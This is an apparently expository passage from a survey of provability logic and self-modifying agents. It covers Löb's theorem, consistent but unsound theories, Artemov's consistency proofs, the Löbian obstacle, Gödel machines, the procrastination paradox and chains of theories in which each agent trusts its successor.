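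We can add T's reflection principle to T as new axioms. If T is sound, the enlarged theory is also sound and is stronger than T, but the new axioms cover only the soundness of T, not that of the enlarged theory. By Löb's theorem, an axiom scheme that covered the whole enlarged theory, including the scheme itself, would make that theory inconsistent.

Ahrenbach shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief have the same problem. The usual logic of knowledge includes the axiom "if the agent knows φ, then φ", and the agent knows this axiom. If the agent can also form self-referring sentences, it follows that the agent knows every sentence. The usual logic of belief has only the weaker axiom that the agent does not believe contradictions, but the same reasoning implies that the agent does believe one. Ahrenbach proposes weakening the axioms.

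An agent can safely endorse its proofs one at a time. For any particular number n and sentence φ, T proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ", a fact that Gadsby traces to Gödel. If n does code a proof of φ, then T proves φ. If it doesn't, T can verify that by computation. Either way, the conditional follows. This argument doesn't depend on the truth of T's axioms, so W proves the conditional for each of its own proofs, just as PA does.

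### Theories that prove their own inconsistency

W does differ from PA in that it proves ¬Con(W). If this theorem is false, W has proved a falsehood, and if it is true, W is inconsistent and proves every sentence, including false ones. Either way W is unsound, so a person who reads W's theorems can treat this one as a warning. The agent's designer could automate the check by having the agent stop trusting its theorems if it ever proves its own inconsistency.

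The alarm can also be less direct. Take PA and add the sentence "PA proves that PA is inconsistent". The resulting theory does not prove its own inconsistency, but it proves that it does. If that claim is true, the theory is unsound for the reason just given, and if it is false, the theory has proved a falsehood. Adding more layers of "PA proves that" can place the alarm at any finite depth. Logicians call this depth the height of the theory. W has height 1, the theory with one more layer has height 2, and a theory with no alarm at any depth, such as PA, has infinite height.

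Some unsound theories also have infinite height, so infinite height does not certify soundness. Assume that ZFC is consistent, and let U be PA + ¬Con(ZFC). Its extra axiom is the false eventually-claim that a search for a contradiction in ZFC will stop, so U is not Σ1-sound. U is still consistent, by much the same argument as for W. If it were inconsistent, PA would prove Con(ZFC), and so would ZFC, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

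U also does not prove its own inconsistency. Suppose it did. Then PA would prove "if ZFC is inconsistent, then U is inconsistent". PA can also prove that if ZFC is inconsistent, then PA proves that it is, because a contradiction in ZFC is a finite proof that PA can check. So if ZFC were inconsistent, U's extra axiom would already be a theorem of PA, and any contradiction in U would be a contradiction in PA. PA would therefore prove "if ZFC is inconsistent, then PA is inconsistent", or equivalently that Con(PA) implies Con(ZFC). But ZFC proves Con(PA), so it would prove Con(ZFC), which is again impossible.

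An agent with theory U could go further and assume that its own theory is sound by adding every instance of U's reflection principle. No contradiction would follow. Given the axiom ¬Con(ZFC), U's reflection principle follows from PA's, so a contradiction would mean that PA together with PA's reflection principle proves Con(ZFC). Since ZFC proves both PA and PA's reflection principle, ZFC would again prove its own consistency. This also shows that U has infinite height, because its reflection principle refutes the alarms at every depth.

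| Check | PA | U = PA + ¬Con(ZFC) | W = PA + ¬Con(PA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a contradiction among its theorems? | No | No | No |
| Does it prove its own consistency? | No | No | No |
| Does it endorse each of its proofs individually? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it prove its whole reflection principle? | No | No | No |
| Does it prove its own inconsistency? | No | No | Yes |
| Does adding its reflection principle cause a contradiction? | No | No | Yes |
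| Is it sound? | Yes | No | No |

The agent with theory U waits for its search, just as the waiting agent does. It could not learn from the table that its theory differs from PA.

### One logic for three kinds of consistency

PA and U might differ in some subtler law about what they can prove. Provability logic, which studies such laws, writes □p for "p is provable" and ◇p for "p is consistent with the theory", meaning that not-p is not provable. A law must hold whatever sentences its letters stand for. Two examples are □(p → q) → (□p → □q) and Löb's theorem in the form □(□p → p) → □p. These two laws, ordinary propositional logic, and the rule that lets us put □ in front of any law generate the system GL, named after Gödel and Löb. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL contains exactly the laws that PA can prove about its own provability. Saitou and Noguchi have also checked that result in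 Lean.

Cheng reports that Albert Visser extended Solovay's theorem to theories that are not Σ1-sound but have infinite height. The provability logic of these theories is also exactly GL. U is such a theory, so PA and U prove the same laws of provability logic, each about its own provability.

Testing for a stronger form of consistency does not avoid the problem. *1-Consistency and the Diamond* (Boolos, 1985) shows that 1-consistency (Σ1-soundness) obeys exactly the same laws as ordinary consistency. Boolos calls a sentence 1-provable if PA proves it from some true never-claim as an extra premise, and he reads □ as "1-provable" and ◇ as "1-consistent with PA". The facts about provability that Löb's theorem requires also hold for 1-provability, and Boolos adapts Solovay's proof to show that the logic is again GL. He had proved the same for ω-consistency in 1980.

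One theorem of GL states that if the theory is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the statement that it is inconsistent. We get W by applying this theorem to plain consistency. If we apply it to 1-consistency instead, we get a theory that is 1-consistent even though one of its axioms is the false statement that PA is 1-inconsistent. The ω-consistent version is essentially Kreisel's theory from the previous section.

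Boolos's result means that the limits on self-checking apply at each of these levels. PA cannot prove that it is 1-consistent, even with every true never-claim added as an axiom. No program could list all those axioms, so this is far more help than an actual agent could get.

The three properties are not equivalent, despite this result. For instance, Con(PA) is 1-provable because it is a true never-claim, but it is not provable. GL cannot express how the properties are related, because its single □ can stand for only one of them at a time. Giorgi Japaridze's logic GLP can, because it has a separate operator [n] for each number n, with higher numbers standing for stronger kinds of provability. *Münchhausen provability* (2019) describes two ways to interpret these operators. In modern treatments, [n] usually means provable with all true Πn sentences as additional axioms. Japaridze's original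 reading allowed up to n nested uses of the ω-rule, which infers "every number has P" from the infinitely many premises P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on. Either addition lets a reasoner prove the consistency of the level below, but an agent restricted to its own theory has neither.

These laws also hold for every choice of sentence. They describe how provability and consistency behave in general, and cannot settle whether a particular axiom such as ¬Con(ZFC) is true.

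### Theories that do prove their own consistency

Logicians have found several ways around Gödel's second theorem. The simplest is to change what counts as a proof. Whittle's *Proving Unprovability* (2017) discusses a variant of PA in which a proof of a sentence counts only if it is shorter than any proof of the sentence's negation. Because PA is consistent, the variant has the same theorems as PA, and it proves its own consistency. But the same change also works for the inconsistent system of Gottlob Frege's *Grundgesetze*. The modified system is consistent because its definition of proof excludes contradictions, and Whittle objects that this trivialises the question.

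Dan Willard keeps a standard definition of proof and weakens the arithmetic. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, calls a theory self-justifying if its axioms and method of deduction never lead to a contradiction and the theory proves this. He starts from Stephen Kleene's idea of adding an axiom that means "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this one". Adding this axiom to PA produces a contradiction, because Gödel's argument applies to the enlarged theory.

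Willard's theories avoid this because they do not prove that multiplication is total, meaning that any two numbers have a product. They can still express facts about products with a three-place relation, "x times y is z", and prove all of PA's never-claims when these are written with such relations. But constructing Gödel's self-referring sentences requires unrestricted multiplication, so a theory that cannot prove that products exist cannot complete the construction.

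Willard's theories give up a lot, and other theorems show that much of this loss is unavoidable. Some of his theories prove that any two numbers have a sum, but they prove their own consistency only relative to semantic tableaux, a method of proof that has no rule for inferring B from A and "if A then B". Willard showed that no natural theory can prove even this kind of consistency about itself if it also proves that any two numbers have a product. A theory must give up still more to prove its own consistency under ordinary deduction. Robert Solovay, building on work by Pavel Pudlák and others, showed that a consistent theory with standard laws of addition and multiplication cannot do so if it has the axiom that every number has a successor.

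Even where the method succeeds, it addresses only consistency. Both parts of Willard's definition concern contradictions, and neither requires the theory's axioms to be true.

### Artemov's schematic reading

Sergei Artemov keeps both PA and the standard definition of proof, but argues that Con(PA) is the wrong way to state consistency. Con(PA) concerns every "number" in every structure that satisfies PA, including nonstandard numbers, which code no actual proof. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), he attributes to Hilbert the view that consistency is instead an infinite series of statements: "0 does not code a proof of a contradiction", "1 does not code a proof of a contradiction", and so on.

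PA proves each statement in the series, but Artemov also requires a selector proof. This consists of a program that, given n, constructs a PA-proof of the statement about n, and a single PA-proof that the program always succeeds. Artemov's program takes a derivation D and finds a rank high enough to cover every formula in it. It then uses the truth formula for that rank to show, line by line, that everything in D is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, D does not prove it. Tarski's theorem prevents PA from using one truth formula for all derivations, but the program only needs one that works for D, and this always exists. Artemov (2026) concludes in *Provability of Consistency* that PA proves its own consistency, and that this removes a supposed logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves.

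The mathematics is accepted, but its significance is disputed. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, objected that an inconsistent theory can meet a closely related condition, namely that T proves, for each n, that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T. IΣ1 proves that every theory containing Q meets this condition, including PA + 0 = 1. If T is consistent, each of these statements is true and provable in T by computation, and if T is inconsistent, it proves everything. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, turns this argument into an explicit selector proof that works for any theory extending a weak arithmetic, consistent or not.

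Artemov replied to Heck that this condition was not the real proposal, and Heck answered that Artemov's proof established only the condition. The 2026 paper gives a fuller reply, requiring a selector to come from a genuine mathematical argument for consistency and excluding selectors that exploit the fact that an inconsistent theory proves everything. Artemov grants that this calls for informal judgement, but points out that those on Gödel's side need it too, for example to reject contrived consistency sentences that PA does prove.

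This requirement rules out PA + 0 = 1 but not W. Gadsby notes that Artemov's argument works for any theory that can define suitable truth formulas for each rank, as W can. Given a derivation in W, the waiting agent shows line by line that every formula in it is true. It proves that the axiom ¬Con(PA) is true by using that same axiom. A person who knows that PA is consistent will reject this step, but the agent has no grounds for doing so. Its conclusion that the derivation does not end in 0 = 1 is still correct.

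Gadsby also shows that PA has a selector proof of another theory's consistency exactly when PA proves that Con(PA) implies that theory's consistency. W meets this condition because PA can prove the relevant version of Gödel's second theorem. PA + Con(PA) does not meet it, as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire had each pointed out to Artemov. PA can therefore certify the consistency of the unsound theory W in this way, but not that of the sound theory PA + Con(PA). An AI system that verified itself by Artemov's method would show that its derivations do not end in a contradiction, but not whether its axioms are true.

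### Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

Most people who use PA believe that its theorems are true, although PA cannot prove that they are. Philosophers disagree about whether accepting PA already includes this belief or the belief needs separate support. Whittle begins from the natural thought that anyone who accepts a theory of sets also accepts that it is consistent.

*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) discusses a formal argument for the stronger view that anyone who accepts a theory is committed to its reflection principle. The argument assumes invariance and reflection. Invariance means, roughly, that a person's commitments stay the same when the theory's axioms are replaced with an equivalent list. Reflection means, roughly, that anyone who accepts as axioms that 0 has a property, that 1 has it, and so on, is committed to every number having it. For each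 n, PA proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ", so by invariance we may count these sentences among its axioms. By reflection, anyone who accepts PA is then committed to the general statement that if some number codes a proof of φ, then φ.

The weak point is the step from separate proofs about each number to a claim about every number, which cannot be made within PA. If the waiting agent took this step, it would go from "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1", which W proves for each n, to Con(PA), which contradicts its extra axiom. On this view, anyone who accepts W is committed to a contradiction. An agent that accepts U is committed to U's reflection principle, but no contradiction follows, so the agent would only become more confident in a false theory.

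In *Logical Akrasia*, Andersen (2024) grants that users of PA are committed to its consistency and asks whether they are being rational. Akrasia is the ancient Greek term for acting against one's own judgement, and philosophers now apply it to belief as well. In one of Andersen's examples, a doctor correctly works out a dose, then learns that a drug has probably impaired her reasoning. She still believes her answer, but also believes that it is irrational to do so. Logical akrasia is a commitment to a logical principle that one's own theory does not endorse.

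According to Andersen, anyone who uses PA relies on its consistency, because an inconsistent theory could not help them tell truths from falsehoods. But PA does not prove Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent. Users can add this statement as an axiom, but then they rely on the consistency of the enlarged theory, and so on without end. So they must either suspend judgement about PA's consistency, which Andersen finds extremely odd, or accept that they are akratic at every stage.

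Andersen suggests two responses. One is to deny that Con(PA) is the kind of logical principle a theory ought to endorse. The other is to drop the ideal that a person's theory should prove everything the person relies on, and to require only that the person's wider practice of inquiry can justify it. The second seems more promising, because no consistent theory of this strength can meet the original ideal, whereas the wider practice can include reasons from outside PA, such as Gentzen's consistency proof. But those reasons rest on assumptions that PA cannot prove, so someone who doubts PA may doubt them too.

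Andersen's reason for the commitment applies to soundness as well as consistency, because someone who uses PA to find out whether a program halts needs PA's answer to be true. Someone who relies on U needs U's answers to be true, and so has the same commitment. Andersen also distinguishes weak akrasia, in which the theory does not prove the principle, from strong akrasia, in which the theory refutes it. A waiting agent that relied on its own consistency would be strongly akratic, because W refutes Con(W). Agents that rely on the consistency of PA or of U are only weakly akratic, even though PA is sound and U is not.

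## Agents that trust their successors and put a task off forever

An agent that can rewrite its own code or build another agent has to judge reasoning that has not happened yet. It cannot predict everything its successor will do, because a successor worth building will find solutions that the agent has not found. But it can examine the successor's method. If the successor will act only on proofs, the agent needs to know whether what the successor proves will be true, so the limits on self-endorsement affect what the agent does.

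### Approving a successor

Fallenstein and Soares build their agent from three parts. A fallback policy gives a default action for each observation, such as "do nothing". A suggester proposes a different action, along with a proof in some theory T that the action's expected utility is at least that of the default. The suggester may be clever but need not be trustworthy. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise. As long as T is sound, a bad suggester can never make the agent do worse than its fallback policy.

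Suppose the suggested action is to install a successor with the same three parts, whose verifier uses a theory T′. The suggester needs a proof in T that installing it is at least as good as the agent's default action. Fallenstein and Soares give the natural argument, which is that the successor will take either its own default action or one it has proved in T′ to be at least as good. If T′ proves only truths, that action really is at least as good. So the successor does no worse than its own fallback policy, and the agent can choose a successor whose fallback policy is no worse than the agent's own default.

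T can prove every step of this argument except the one that relies on T′ proving only truths. That step requires a trust axiom, which states, for each property φ, "for every number n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n)". This is the reflection principle for T′ with a variable added. The agent needs the variable because it doesn't know which action the successor will choose, so it has to reason about all the possible actions at once.

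### The Löbian obstacle

If the successor keeps the agent's own theory, so that T′ is T, then T is inconsistent. This follows from Löb's theorem, which rules out any consistent theory that includes ZFC and the trust axiom for itself. Fallenstein and Soares point out the absurd consequence that every action open to the successor is at least as good as the successor's default. The fallback policy would then be the worst possible.

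If both agents use plain ZFC instead, there is no contradiction, but without a trust axiom the agent cannot complete the argument for a successor that is an exact copy of itself, or for a copy with one faster subroutine. This is the Löbian obstacle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. *Vingean Reflection*, a forum post, mentions that an agent with a strict safety requirement may want to destroy itself because it cannot prove that it will be safe in the future.

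To approve a successor, an agent that reasons in T needs a general premise about every proof the successor might find, because those proofs do not exist yet. Some critics think that this obstacle comes from a wrong idea of trust. They argue that anyone who uses a theory already takes its theorems to be true, without deriving this from the theory, and can take the same attitude to theorems that another agent proves. This is right about finished proofs, which the agent can check one at a time before using their conclusions. For future proofs, the agent still cannot finish the argument unless the attitude supplies the general premise, and in that case the agent is in effect reasoning in a stronger theory, which includes the assumption that T's theorems are true but no such assumption about its own.

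### Acting on "it is provable that φ"

An agent has the same difficulty trusting its own past reasoning. *Vingean Reflection* describes an agent that has run out of memory, so it writes a hard-won theorem φ in a notebook. When it reads the entry a week later, it can conclude that it once proved φ, and therefore that φ is provable, but it cannot conclude φ itself.

The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed that the agent should act on "φ is provable" as it would on φ, without adding φ to its theorems. It would do the same for "it is provable that φ is provable", and so on for any number of layers. This is harmless for a Σ1-sound theory such as PA. "φ is provable" is a Σ1 statement, so if PA proves it, it is true, which means PA also proves φ.

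The waiting agent, whose theory is W (PA + ¬Con(PA)), would fare much worse. Since W proves its own inconsistency, it proves, for every sentence φ, that φ is provable in W. Under Weaver's rule, the agent would therefore act on both "this bridge will hold" and "this bridge will not hold". W itself is still consistent, but the agent accepts every sentence. The same happens with a theory that proves its own inconsistency only under more layers of "it is provable that", such as PA with the axiom "PA proves that PA is inconsistent", because the rule lets the agent drop any number of these layers.

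Weaver's rule does not remove the Löbian obstacle, even for sound theories. According to *Vingean Reflection*, the agent can prove that a copy of itself must have had a proof with some number of layers, but it cannot tell the number just by watching the copy.

### Gödel machines

The best-known design for a program that uses proofs to decide when to rewrite itself is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. *Gödel Machines* describes a machine that runs an ordinary problem solver alongside a search for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, its environment and the utility it should maximise. It may rewrite any part of its code, including the proof search, once it has proved that making the change now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Because leaving the code as it is includes the option of making any change the machine might find later, Schmidhuber concludes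 that any change it makes is the best available, not merely an improvement.

This theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, but its proof requires them to be sound, because it infers from "this change is not the best" that the machine could not have proved that the change is the best. For example, a machine with unlimited time might be able to either collect a reward of 0.9 now or search for a contradiction in PA and collect a reward of 1 if it finds one. If its axioms include those of W, it proves that the search will succeed and rewrites itself to do nothing but search. It never collects any reward, although its axioms are consistent.

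Fallenstein and Soares treat a Gödel machine as an agent whose fallback policy is to carry on as the same Gödel machine. It therefore meets the Löbian obstacle whenever it considers a rewrite that keeps its theory. The machine must also prove that a change is strictly better than carrying on. But it cannot prove that its theory is consistent, and if the theory were inconsistent, carrying on might lead the machine to "verify" the best possible policy by luck. Since the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that any change is strictly better.

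Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, but adds that humans could not do much in such cases either. That seems to underestimate humans. A person who trusts ZFC can see that a faster copy of a ZFC-based machine is an improvement, but the machine cannot reach that conclusion. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes a more modest version of the idea, in which self-modifying programs must supply a proof with each modification so that chosen properties of the system survive the change.

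### The button that nobody presses

Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed at some time and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. Pressing is worth 1. Waiting is worth 1 if the button is pressed later and 0 if it never is. The agent presses by default and waits only if it finds a proof that waiting is just as good. Its theory T includes the trust axiom for T itself. Fallenstein and Soares show that the agent can then reason as follows.

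1. If the agent waits, it will face the same choice at the next step with the same code.
2. At that step it will either press the button or wait, and it will wait only if it has proved in T that the button will be pressed anyway.
3. If it presses, the button is pressed.
4. If it has proved that the button will be pressed anyway, then by the trust axiom the button will be pressed.
5. In both cases the button is pressed, even if the agent waits now.
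6. Waiting is therefore worth 1, the same as pressing.

The verifier accepts this proof, and the agent waits. At every later step the agent finds the same proof and waits again, so it never presses the button, although at each step it has a proof that the button will be pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

T is inconsistent here, but none of the six steps uses the contradiction. They use only the agent's trust in its later reasoning. If the agent uses plain ZFC instead, step 4 fails, so it finds no proof and presses the button. The Löbian obstacle thus keeps the ZFC agent from procrastinating, and Fallenstein and Soares warn that a solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

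### An endless chain of theories

Agents can trust their successors without contradiction if each one uses a different theory. Agent n uses a theory Tₙ that proves the next agent's theory, Tₙ₊₁, sound. The simplest attempt defines each Tₙ as PA plus the reflection principle for Tₙ₊₁. *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined*, Stiennon's write-up of work by Will Sawin and Fallenstein, shows that this attempt fails. The definition is circular, but PA proves that any two sequences of theories satisfying it are equivalent. A sequence of inconsistent theories satisfies it, so the theories in every such sequence are inconsistent.

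A guard condition avoids the problem. Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ only on the condition that no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, the condition holds for every n, and Tₙ can verify its own case by checking finitely many numbers. So each theory proves that the next one is sound. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff introduced a sequence of this kind for self-modifying agents in 2013. According to *Descending Sequences in Reflection Hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025), Albert Visser had already constructed one in 1988.

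To show that these theories are consistent, we assume within ZFC that ZFC is inconsistent, and let N be the smallest number that codes a contradiction. From N onwards the guard fails, so T_N is just PA. Each earlier theory is PA plus the reflection principle for the next theory, so T₀ is the top of a finite tower. ZFC can prove that all such towers are consistent, so it proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent", or equivalently "if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent". If T₀ were in fact inconsistent, ZFC could prove this from the contradiction and would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent. So T₀ is consistent. T₀ also proves that T₁ is consistent, which is true because it is a never-claim, and the same argument passes from each theory to the next.

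Every agent in the chain can approve its successor, which solves the Löbian obstacle. But the chain fails the button test. Steps 1 to 6 still work when the successor uses Tₙ₊₁ instead of T, so given enough time to search, every agent finds a proof that a later agent will press the button, and every agent waits. This time there is no contradiction anywhere. Every theory in the chain proves that the button will be pressed, although no agent ever presses it.

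### Why no such chain is sound

A cleverer guard would not help, because if a program can list an endless chain of theories that include PA, and each theory proves that the next is sound, then every theory in the chain is unsound. This follows from a result of Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh, and Łełyk and Walsh give a proof that adapts easily to this case. The proof uses Σ2-soundness, which, unlike full soundness, can be expressed in a single sentence. A theory is Σ2-sound exactly when adding any true Π2 sentence leaves it consistent.

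Let S be the sentence "some program lists an endless chain of theories that include PA, in which the first is Σ2-sound and each proves that the next is Σ2-sound". Assume S, and call the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. The statement "for every n, Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is Σ2-sound" is true, and it is Π2 because it has the form "every x, some y". Since T₀ is Σ2-sound, it is consistent with this statement. T₀ also proves that T₁ is Σ2-sound. Together, these two statements imply S, because the chain starting at T₁ is an example. So T₀ is consistent with S, and so is PA, which T₀ includes.

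PA can carry out this whole argument, so PA + S proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA + S is therefore inconsistent. This means that PA refutes S, so S is false.

Every theory in the guarded chain proves that the next is sound, and therefore that it is Σ2-sound. If any Tₙ were Σ2-sound, the chain starting from Tₙ would make S true. So no Tₙ is Σ2-sound, and therefore none is sound. The ordinary numbers satisfy only sound theories, so every model of one of these theories is nonstandard.

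The same argument shows that T₀ proves a particular false statement, that ZFC is inconsistent. PA proves that if ZFC is consistent, then every guard holds and each theory proves the next one sound. T₀ also proves that T₁ is Σ2-sound, so it proves "if ZFC is consistent, then S". Since PA refutes S, T₀ proves ¬Con(ZFC). This is the axiom that made U (PA + ¬Con(ZFC)) unsound. In the chain, it follows from requiring each theory to trust the next, without the designers adding it as an axiom.

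In a structure that satisfies T₀, some nonstandard number N codes a contradiction in ZFC. The guard fails at N, so agent N uses plain PA, which has no trust axiom. The agent therefore finds no proof that waiting is safe, and presses the button. The agents' belief that somebody will press the button is true in this structure, but agent N acts after every ordinary step.

### Chains that are sound

The simplest repair is to use only finitely many theories. Fallenstein and Soares describe a tower in which T₀ is ZFC and each Tₙ₊₁ adds the reflection principle for Tₙ. The numbering now runs the other way, so an agent with T₇ builds one with T₆. The towers are consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large infinite set. In the button example, an agent presses the button at T₀ at the latest, because an agent with plain ZFC cannot justify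 waiting. But an agent that starts with T₇ can justify only seven rewrites, each to a weaker theory.

A chain can be endless and sound if each theory proves only that the next one is consistent, not that it is sound. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes such a chain, found with Paul Christiano at a workshop in December 2013. Each Tₙ is PA with one extra axiom: "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent". The theories are consistent by the same argument as before, so all the extra axioms are true and the theories are also sound.

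If a theory is consistent, the never-claims it proves are true. Tₙ can prove that the never-claims proved by Tₙ₊₁ are true in this way, so an agent in this chain can trust its successor's proofs of them. Fallenstein's example is the goal "do not destroy the world", assuming a finite calculation can determine whether the world survives up to any given time. If the successor proves that an action will never lead to the world's destruction, the agent can accept that conclusion.

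"The button will be pressed at some time" claims that something will eventually happen, and a consistent theory can prove false claims of this kind, as W does. So the agent does not accept its successor's proof that somebody will press the button, and presses it itself. This kind of trust lets a goal of never doing harm pass down an endless line of agents, each relying on the next, but it does not let an agent leave a task with no deadline to its successors.

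T₀ proves everything that the later theories prove, and more, but an agent with T₀ has a reason to move to T₁: it can justify building a successor with T₁, but not another with T₀. The loss of strength is limited. Logicians measure a theory's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal, and a sequence of ordinals cannot decrease infinitely often. Fallenstein infers that from some point on, all the theories in the chain have the same strength by this measure.

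### Where the chains stop

For properties between consistency and full soundness in strength, Łełyk and Walsh's results show how much each theory can prove about the next when the theories actually have the property.

| Each theory proves that the next is | Can a program list an endless chain of theories with this property? |
|---|---|
| consistent | Yes |
| Σ1-sound | Yes |
| Σ2-sound | No |
| sound | No |

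Fallenstein's chain belongs in the first row. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay had proved earlier that sound chains of this kind exist. They also found that PA can never prove the general statement that each theory in the chain proves the next one consistent. Fallenstein notes that this limit also applies to the 2013 chain. An agent can verify the link from its own theory to the next, but it cannot use PA to verify that all the links hold.

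The answer changes at Σ2-soundness because the proof that S is false needs T₀ to be consistent with the true Π2 sentence that each theory in the chain vouches for the next. A theory that is only Σ1-sound can contradict this sentence. Łełyk and Walsh also construct endless chains of Σ2-sound theories, but the definitions of these chains are too complex for any program to list the chains, so no line of agents could follow one.

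The second row seems to offer a way for agents to leave open-ended tasks to their successors. If an agent with a Σ1-sound theory proves that the button will be pressed, then it will be pressed. The agents therefore cannot all wait, and at some point one of them must fail to find its proof in the time available and press the button. This is unsurprising given the guard that Łełyk and Walsh use, under which Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ only if every eventually-claim with a proof up to number n in a certain stronger theory is true. To confirm this, an agent has to run the programs that the stronger theory proves will halt, and wait until they do. This kind of trust is safe, but an agent cannot always establish it before it has to act.

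### Deadlines, discounting and delegation that ends

The paradox requires infinitely many steps, which real agents do not have. If the button must be pressed by step 1,000, the last agent has no successor to rely on and presses it. Any consistent theory, even an unsound one such as W, is also right about what happens by a given step. The paradox therefore does not apply to goals with a deadline. If a goal has no deadline, somebody has to choose one, and an agent might still put the task off until the last moment. The example also tests formal accounts of good reasoning. A person sees at once that somebody has to press the button, so an account that does not capture this is incomplete.

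Discounting gives later rewards less weight, so an agent has a reason to press the button today rather than tomorrow. Fallenstein and Soares show that discounting also makes endless trust possible. Suppose that the reward at each step is at most 1 and that the discount factors add up to a finite total, so that rewards beyond a distant enough step hardly matter. Then "action a is at least as good as the default" is equivalent to the claim that, for any time limits s and t, a's rewards up to s, plus the most that could still come after s, are at least the default's rewards up to t. A finite calculation can check each pair of limits if the rewards, the discount factors and the total of the factors are computable rational numbers. The comparison is therefore a never-claim, which an agent in a chain of consistent theories can trust its successor to prove. However, discounting changes the agent's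 goal, since the original agent did not care when the button was pressed.

Another diagnosis is that the delegation never ends. Each agent leaves the task to the next, like a recursive program without a base case. If every handover had to lower a counter that started at some finite number, the last agent would have to press the button. A commenter on *Vingean Reflection* similarly requires that, for any decision, some particular version of the agent must have done the checking instead of passing it on. This seems the right requirement for tasks that must get done, but it restricts the agent, which must decide in advance how many times it may pass a task on, or at least adopt a rule that guarantees an end.

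### Probabilities instead of proofs

Christiano and colleagues devised a logic in 2013 that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those same probabilities, partly to avoid the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares report that this logic is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

Reflective oracles, which grew out of Christiano's logic, make the failure easy to see. A reflective oracle answers whether a program's probability of giving a certain output is above or below a given threshold, even if the program itself consults the oracle. To avoid paradoxes, the oracle may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold.

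Let Bₙ be the event that agent n or some later agent presses the button. Each agent n asks the oracle for the probability of Bₙ₊₁. If it is below 1, the agent must press the button. If it is 1, the agent may press or not. Suppose the probability of some Bₙ were below 1. Then the probability of Bₙ₊₁ would also be below 1, because Bₙ happens whenever Bₙ₊₁ does. Agent n would have to press the button, so Bₙ would have probability 1, which is a contradiction. The oracle must therefore give every Bₙ probability 1, so no agent is forced to press. The oracle's answers can be consistent even if no agent ever presses the button, because each probability of 1 is justified only by the next one.

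### Trust based on expected utility

More recently, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) asked in *Understanding Trust* when an agent that makes decisions without proofs would want to change itself. They say that an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another if the first, given the chance, does not prefer to modify the second. They start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned its situation.

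In one version of this theory, the agent chooses a complete policy, an action for every possible observation, in a single calculation. Such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as it expects its utility to depend on its outward behaviour and not on how it produces that behaviour. Any policy that involves self-modification has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because a single calculation decides everything and no part of the agent has to trust another.

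The other version chooses each action separately, without knowing what the agent will choose elsewhere, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, an agent must choose between a red and a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it believes its other choice will probably be red, it chooses red. It would gain from modifying itself, so a theorem about trust has to exclude such cases.

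The main theorem states that an agent of this second kind never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, given five assumptions.

- Each self-modification changes the agent's choice in one other situation only, and does not force further self-modifications.
- The agent expects a self-modification to be worth exactly as much as an outwardly identical action combined with making the altered choice anyway.
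- The agent expects its choice in the other situation to be at least as good as the best specific choice it could now name.
- The agent is certain that the best choice in the other situation, considered alone, is also part of the best combination of choices.
- The agent knows that it follows this decision theory, though not which actions the theory will select.

The proof compares a self-modification that forces a later choice with leaving that choice open. The second assumption implies that the self-modification is worth no more than the best combination of a present action and a later choice. The third implies that leaving the later choice to the agent's own procedure is worth at least as much as that combination. The fourth and fifth let the agent conclude that it will actually follow this procedure, so it gains nothing by forcing the choice.

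Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the third assumption is very strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of unsigned research notes, works out what happens when the assumption holds only approximately. An error in the agent's estimate of its later choice carries through without growing, so a self-modification can look better by at most the size of that error. The agent would stop wanting to modify itself only if these errors shrank towards zero as it learned, for all the later choices it might alter.

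The theorem also assumes that the agent can calculate expectations about its own expectations, which no practical method yet allows. Even with such a method, satisfying the five assumptions would not guarantee that the agent's beliefs were true, because every quantity in the assumptions is an expectation under those beliefs. If we moved an agent that satisfies the assumptions, with the same beliefs, to a world where those beliefs were false, it would still satisfy them. It would see no reason to change itself and would pass its false beliefs on to its later versions.

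## Coherent probabilities that are wrong

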